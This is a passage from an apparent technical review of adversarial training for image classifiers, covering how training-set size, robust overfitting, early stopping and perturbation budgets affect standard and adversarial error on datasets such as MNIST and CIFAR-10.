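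Above about two examples per dimension, the harm disappears. No direction in the noise coordinates can then classify every training example correctly, so memorising no longer adds to the margin, and both methods put all their weight on the signal. The theorem covers only n up to p − 1, but the same margin calculation extends to this range.

Clarysse and colleagues explained the harm by splitting the adversarial error into the standard error and the susceptibility, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label the attack can change. At n = 50 in the table, adversarial training lowers the susceptibility from 36.5% to 21.3%, but it does so partly by ignoring the signal, and the standard error rises by much more. A classifier that ignored the first coordinate entirely would have no susceptibility and an error of 50%.

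The direction of the attack matters because a directed attack lowers the margin only through the signal weight, which makes the noise relatively more useful for increasing the margin. The ℓ2 attack on the Gaussian mixture, by contrast, left the maximum-margin direction unchanged. Clarysse and colleagues extended their theorem to small ℓ1 attacks, which concentrate on the input with the largest weight.

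### Directed attacks on images

Clarysse and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave similarly by pasting photographs of birds onto random backgrounds and training a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The adversary could lighten or darken the bird but not the background. Adversarial training gave a higher adversarial error than ordinary training when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and a lower one when there were more. When the adversary instead added motion blur to the bird, adversarial training hurt slightly with 20 images and helped with 50.

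In the conference version of the paper, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) stressed that the harm from the lighting attack appeared even where ordinary training had a standard error below 10%. So the effect is not limited to models that have learned almost nothing.

Early stopping reduced the harm but did not remove it. When both methods stopped at their best point on held-out data, the adversarial error with 20 images and the lighting attack averaged 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for ordinary training.

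They also tested on small colour photographs from ten classes, where the adversary could black out a 2 × 2-pixel square. The table gives their results for four network architectures and 500 training images. Each pair lists ordinary training first.

| Network | Standard error | Susceptibility | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
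| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Susceptibility fell in every network, but standard error rose enough to increase the adversarial error. Searching more thoroughly for the most damaging square during training raised the adversarial error further, as expected if the attack removes useful signal. All these runs used the same random subset of images, so they do not show how much the results would vary with a different subset. The 2-point increase for ResNet34 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

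### Opposite predictions for large datasets

The next table applies the test to these problems and to several from earlier sections.

| Problem | Standard risk of the population robust minimiser | Gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian classes, linear loss, budget below every class mean | Lowest possible | Zero |
| The same classes, budget above the class mean in some coordinate | Higher | Positive |
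| Linear regression with noise, ℓ2 attack | Higher | Positive |
| Linear regression without noise, ℓ2 budget below 0.80 | Lowest possible | Zero |
| Staircase regression | Lowest possible | Zero |
| Directed attack smaller than the class mean | Lowest possible | Zero |

Once data are plentiful, adding more closes the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training in the staircase problem, but widens it towards a positive limit in noisy regression. Collecting more data can therefore make adversarial training as accurate as ordinary training only in the staircase problem.

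A gap that grows at moderate sample sizes may either close or persist as the sample grows further. Against a weak adversary, the gap in the Gaussian problem of Chen and colleagues first widens, possibly for a long time, even though the problem passes the test. The test's result can also depend on how one measures risk. For the Gaussian mixture under a moderate ℓ2 attack, the permanent gap appears in the hinge loss but not in the error rate.

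For images, there is some reason to expect the gap to close with more data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in benchmark datasets of real images are separated, and proved that a sufficiently smooth classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on them. But adversarial training is not guaranteed to converge to such a classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, which fits a small-sample explanation, although the gap could still level off above zero.

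## Do neural networks trained on images behave this way?

In experiments on image networks, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images somewhat, and the drop shrinks as the training set grows from about a thousand images to tens of thousands. The exact analyses predict this pattern for a weak adversary. However, the experiments that varied the amount of data mostly used small perturbations, and few measured the adversarial error at each training set size. Deep networks also overfit under adversarial training in a way that depends on training time.

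### The gap on MNIST

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training over a range of training-set sizes. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits, a small residual network on CIFAR-10's colour photographs, and a larger residual network on ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad classes. They generated the attacks using projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget, and repeated the comparison with an ℓ∞ budget.

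With few training images, the adversarially trained networks were sometimes more accurate on unperturbed images than the standard networks, particularly on MNIST. As the training set grew, they became the less accurate of the two, so the robust-standard gap went from negative to positive, as it does in linear regression. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the trade-off might be permanent.

The MNIST results are weak evidence for this. On the full training set, ordinary training reached an accuracy of 99.31%, and adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 reached 99.24%. The difference is seven images in a test set of 10,000, which could easily be chance. With a budget of 0.5, adversarial training did slightly better than ordinary training. Accuracy clearly fell only at the largest budgets, by 1.5 percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and 1.9 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

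Raghunathan and colleagues reran the ℓ∞ experiment in 2019 with the same budget of 0.3, using a three-layer convolutional network and between 120 and 60,000 training images. This time adversarial training gave lower error on unperturbed images than ordinary training. Its advantage was largest with few images and shrank as both networks approached the same small error. The team attributed the loss of accuracy in the earlier experiment to adversarial training that had not converged. A different random initialisation made it converge faster and removed the loss, while the network still classified 91% of test images correctly under attack. Initialisation made no difference to ordinary training.

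A second experiment by Tsipras and colleagues supports this explanation. When they replaced half of each training batch with unperturbed images, standard accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 rose from 97.37% to 99.17%, while adversarial accuracy fell only from 89.92% to 89.51%. If robustness had required the lower standard accuracy, adversarial accuracy should have fallen more.

### The gap on CIFAR-10

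On CIFAR-10 the gap is larger and does not depend on one choice of initialisation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra filters in each layer, on subsets ranging from 1,250 images to all 50,000. The ℓ∞ budgets ran from 1/255 to 4/255, where 1/255 is one of the 255 brightness steps from black to white. They trained each network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), long enough for it to label all its unperturbed training images correctly. Adversarial training gave a higher standard error than ordinary training, and the gap shrank as the training set grew.

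With only about 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly more accurate than ordinary training. The gap must therefore have grown between 100 and 1,250 images before it started to shrink. This reconciles the result with that of Tsipras and colleagues, who emphasised the growth. Chen and colleagues also derived a gap that grows and then shrinks in roughly this way for a weak adversary in the Gaussian problem, although their gap never starts below zero.

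The gap's early growth is weak evidence about its cause. With no training data, both networks can only guess, so the gap starts at zero and has to grow if adversarial training reduces accuracy at any later size, whatever the mechanism. The later decline is more informative, but part of it may only reflect that both errors are falling. Most of the gap in percentage points can close while the adversarially trained network still makes many more mistakes than the other.

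The table gives the gap on the full CIFAR-10 training set under ℓ∞ attacks. The last column gives the adversarially trained network's adversarial error at the same budget.

| Source | Network | Budget | Ordinary training: standard error | Adversarial training: standard error | Gap, in points | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 1/255 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 0.5 | 14.4% |
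| Raghunathan and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 2/255 | 5.4% | 7.3% | 1.9 | 22.1% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Small ResNet | 2/255 | 7.8% | 10.4% | 2.6 | 30.1% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Small ResNet | 4/255 | 7.8% | 13.5% | 5.7 | 42.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Small ResNet | 8/255 | 7.8% | 20.4% | 12.6 | 58.1% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Wide ResNet, 28 layers, much wider | 8/255 | 4.8% | 12.7% | 7.9 | 54.2% |

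At a budget of 2/255, the 40-layer network makes 36% more mistakes after adversarial training than after ordinary training. At 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 studies use, the adversarially trained wider network makes more than 2.5 times as many mistakes as it does after ordinary training. The gap between the two kinds of training at this budget is 12.6 points for the small ResNet and 7.9 for the much larger one.

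The experiments that varied the number of labelled images stopped at half the usual perturbation budget. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues explained that their 40-layer network was too small to fit the perturbed training images at larger budgets. They reported one result at 8/255, using the wider network and 500,000 additional unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinarily trained network.

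With the extra images, standard error was 3.6% after ordinary training and 8.2% after adversarial training, so the gap fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Adversarial error fell from 54.2% to 41.5%. Some of the improvement in standard error may come from a change in the loss, which weighted perturbed and unperturbed images equally. For the small ResNet of Tsipras and colleagues, mixing the two kinds of image raised standard accuracy by about 5 points at this budget. But it lowered adversarial accuracy by about 4 points, so the change in the loss cannot explain the drop in adversarial error.

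### Robust error rises during training

As ordinary training continues, a network usually keeps improving on test images, or at least doesn't get worse. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, the error on attacked test images rises while the error on attacked training images keeps falling, an effect the paper called robust overfitting.

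Their main example is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They cut the step size by a factor of ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. The adversarial test error was lowest shortly after the first cut, at 43.2%, and rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

The next table compares the point in each training run where the network had the lowest adversarial error, labeled "best", with the end of the run. The standard errors come from the same two points. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

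| Dataset and attack | Adversarial error: best → end | Standard error: best → end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% → 45.6% | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% → 26.4% | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% → 31.1% | 11.3% → 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% → 62.5% | 37.5% → 39.9% |
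| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% → 85.5% | 37.0% → 50.5% |

In five of the seven runs, the standard error fell slightly while the adversarial error rose, so monitoring only unperturbed images would have given no reason to stop training. The ImageNet figures are less certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had published, and its error fluctuated widely towards the end. The adversarial error on ImageNet rose even more under an ℓ2 attack, from 63.0% to 94.8%, but the paper gives three different values for that attack's budget.

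Stopping training early avoids the damage, and a practitioner can choose when to stop without looking at the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the version of an 18-layer network that did best on them under attack. Its adversarial test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack, had a reported adversarial error of 43.4%. Its error rose to 50.6% when it was rerun to convergence. Basic adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack as the published TRADES result.

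Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty in linear regression, but not in these networks. The best ridge penalty Rice and colleagues found gave an adversarial error of 55.2% at the end of training, compared with 46.9% from early stopping. An ℓ1 penalty gave 53.0%. Altering the training images came closer to early stopping, with an error of 48.8% from masking a square patch of each image and 49.1% from blending pairs of images. Stronger settings of these methods made the network underfit, and weaker ones let it overfit.

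*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranks training examples by difficulty and attributes the rise in test error to training the network to fit the hardest ones under attack. The methods that reduced overfitting all avoided fitting those examples. The paper's theoretical results for linear and more general models also show that the harm from training on hard examples increases with the attack budget. This agrees with Donhauser and colleagues' conjecture about why a heavy penalty helps linear classifiers.

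Robust overfitting happens with a fixed training set, so it is not a case of more data causing harm, but it affects how one should measure the effect of data. Raghunathan and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks until the networks fitted the data, well past the point where early stopping would have ended training. Their gap in standard error would probably look similar with early stopping, because standard error on CIFAR-10 changes by only about half a point during robust overfitting. However, early stopping could substantially change a curve of adversarial error against sample size.

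### Wider networks still help

Rice and colleagues tested whether widening a network has a similar effect to training it for longer, since both make it easier to fit the training data. They used 28-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ attack. The adversarial test error at the end of training showed model-wise double descent, rising over a range of widths and then falling again as the networks became wider still.

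However, double descent doesn't explain robust overfitting. At every width, the adversarial error ended well above its lowest value during training. Past the peak, wider networks had lower error, but training them for longer still raised it. The lowest error during training also kept falling as the networks grew, so it helps to combine early stopping with a large network.

The widest networks in the experiment showed no sign of the behavior found with random features, where a large enough adversarially trained model predicts almost zero for every new input. This does not contradict the limit for fixed features, because these networks can learn their features and the experiment covered only a limited range of widths. But it suggests that the limit poorly predicts how networks of ordinary size behave.

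### Does adding clean data ever raise the error?

Under ordinary training, more data can make a deep network worse. Nakkiran credited experiments from 2019 with showing this and described it as a consequence of double descent. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes a typical case, in which two medium-sized networks train for the same large number of epochs and the one with less data does better on the test set. Double descent is most prominent when some labels are wrong, and early stopping reduces it.

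These conditions are uncommon in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent should no longer appear when practitioners use early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. It suggests this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally do not find double descent.

None of the image experiments described here showed that adding correctly labelled images raised the adversarial error of adversarially trained networks, but they were not a thorough search for such a rise. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the standard accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues plotted the difference between two networks' errors, which would hide a rise that affected both. Successive training set sizes on CIFAR-10 also differed by up to a factor of two and a half. The broad peak in adversarially trained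 linear regression would probably show up at that spacing, but a narrower one might not.

The rise in adversarial error that Clarysse and colleagues found under directed attacks comes from having too little data. Training on more images reversed it for both the bird images and CIFAR-10 photographs with a small blacked-out square.

More data might also raise the standard error. Min and colleagues predicted this, but their experiments used only simulated data, as Raghunathan and colleagues noted. A rise on real images would be hard to interpret, because incomplete training alone can raise the standard error of an adversarially trained network. A convincing test would report the training error under attack at every sample size and repeat the experiment with several initialisations.

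The available evidence suggests that larger datasets help. Rice and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 images labelled by another network. Its lowest adversarial error was 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the extra images. The error no longer rose steadily late in training, although it fluctuated a lot between epochs. Adding images was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and it worked best when combined with early stopping.

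*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examines how far such improvements can go, using scaling laws and an evaluation of human judgements. Scaling laws are formulas for how performance changes with resources such as data and computation. The human comparison matters because an attack may change an image enough that people no longer agree with its original label. Such a perturbation is not consistent, so more data cannot remove errors on these images.

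### Is the usual budget weak or strong?

The theory predicts different behaviour depending on whether the budget ε is smaller or larger than the class mean μ. To apply it to images, we need some equivalent of μ.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change each colour value by about 3% of its range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the total change can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74. This is about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 128/255, which helps explain why the ℓ∞ attack does more damage in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

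One candidate for μ is half the distance between the closest images of different classes. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the adversary can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues cited a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 100% of its training images correctly under attack, and test results reported elsewhere for the same network correspond to ε = 8/255. Few or no pairs of differently labelled training images can therefore be within 2ε = 16/255 of each other, unless the attack failed to find the worst perturbations. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the classes in real image datasets are separated, so the usual budget of 8/255 is weak by this measure.

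The theory's μ, however, is half the difference between the class averages in a single coordinate. Tsipras and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity, the average product of each pixel's value and the label, for a linear classifier that distinguishes the digits 5 and 7. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.2. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly associated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose association fell below a threshold set by the budget, and kept only a small number of pixels.

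This is the rule that Chen and colleagues' problem leads to, in which training discards every coordinate whose estimated mean is smaller than ε. For most pixels in this example, the adversary is therefore strong, even though the same budget is too small to make most 5s look like 7s. The discarded pixels carried useful information, since accuracy on unperturbed training images fell from 98.4% to 94.1%. (The test results are unreliable, because the paper's table gives the adversarially trained classifier a higher accuracy under attack than without one, which is impossible.)

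A deep network can combine pixels into features, so neither measure gives the right μ for it. The relevant quantities are how well the learned features separate the classes and how far the budget can move those features. The ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the pixel where they differ most, and that pixel may have nothing to do with their classes. The distance between the closest pair also shrinks as a dataset grows, because there are more pairs to choose from.

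The theoretical example in Tsipras and colleagues shows that distances between images can be misleading. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are normal with variance 1 and mean ηy, where y is the label. If d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, averaging these weak features gives an accuracy of 99.9%. But an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, about 0.11, can reverse the mean of every weak feature, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%.

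All other classifiers face the same conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 99% has an adversarial accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an accuracy of 95% both with and without the attack. The gap in standard accuracy between the two is therefore about 5 points, however much data the learner has.

Yet a dataset drawn from this distribution would look well separated. Two examples with opposite labels typically differ by about 5 in at least one coordinate, because noise in 3,072 coordinates produces some large differences by chance. Even the closest such pair among 50,000 examples would be nearly 4 apart by this measure, about 35 times the budget. So well-separated training images do not show that the adversary is weak or that more data will close the gap.
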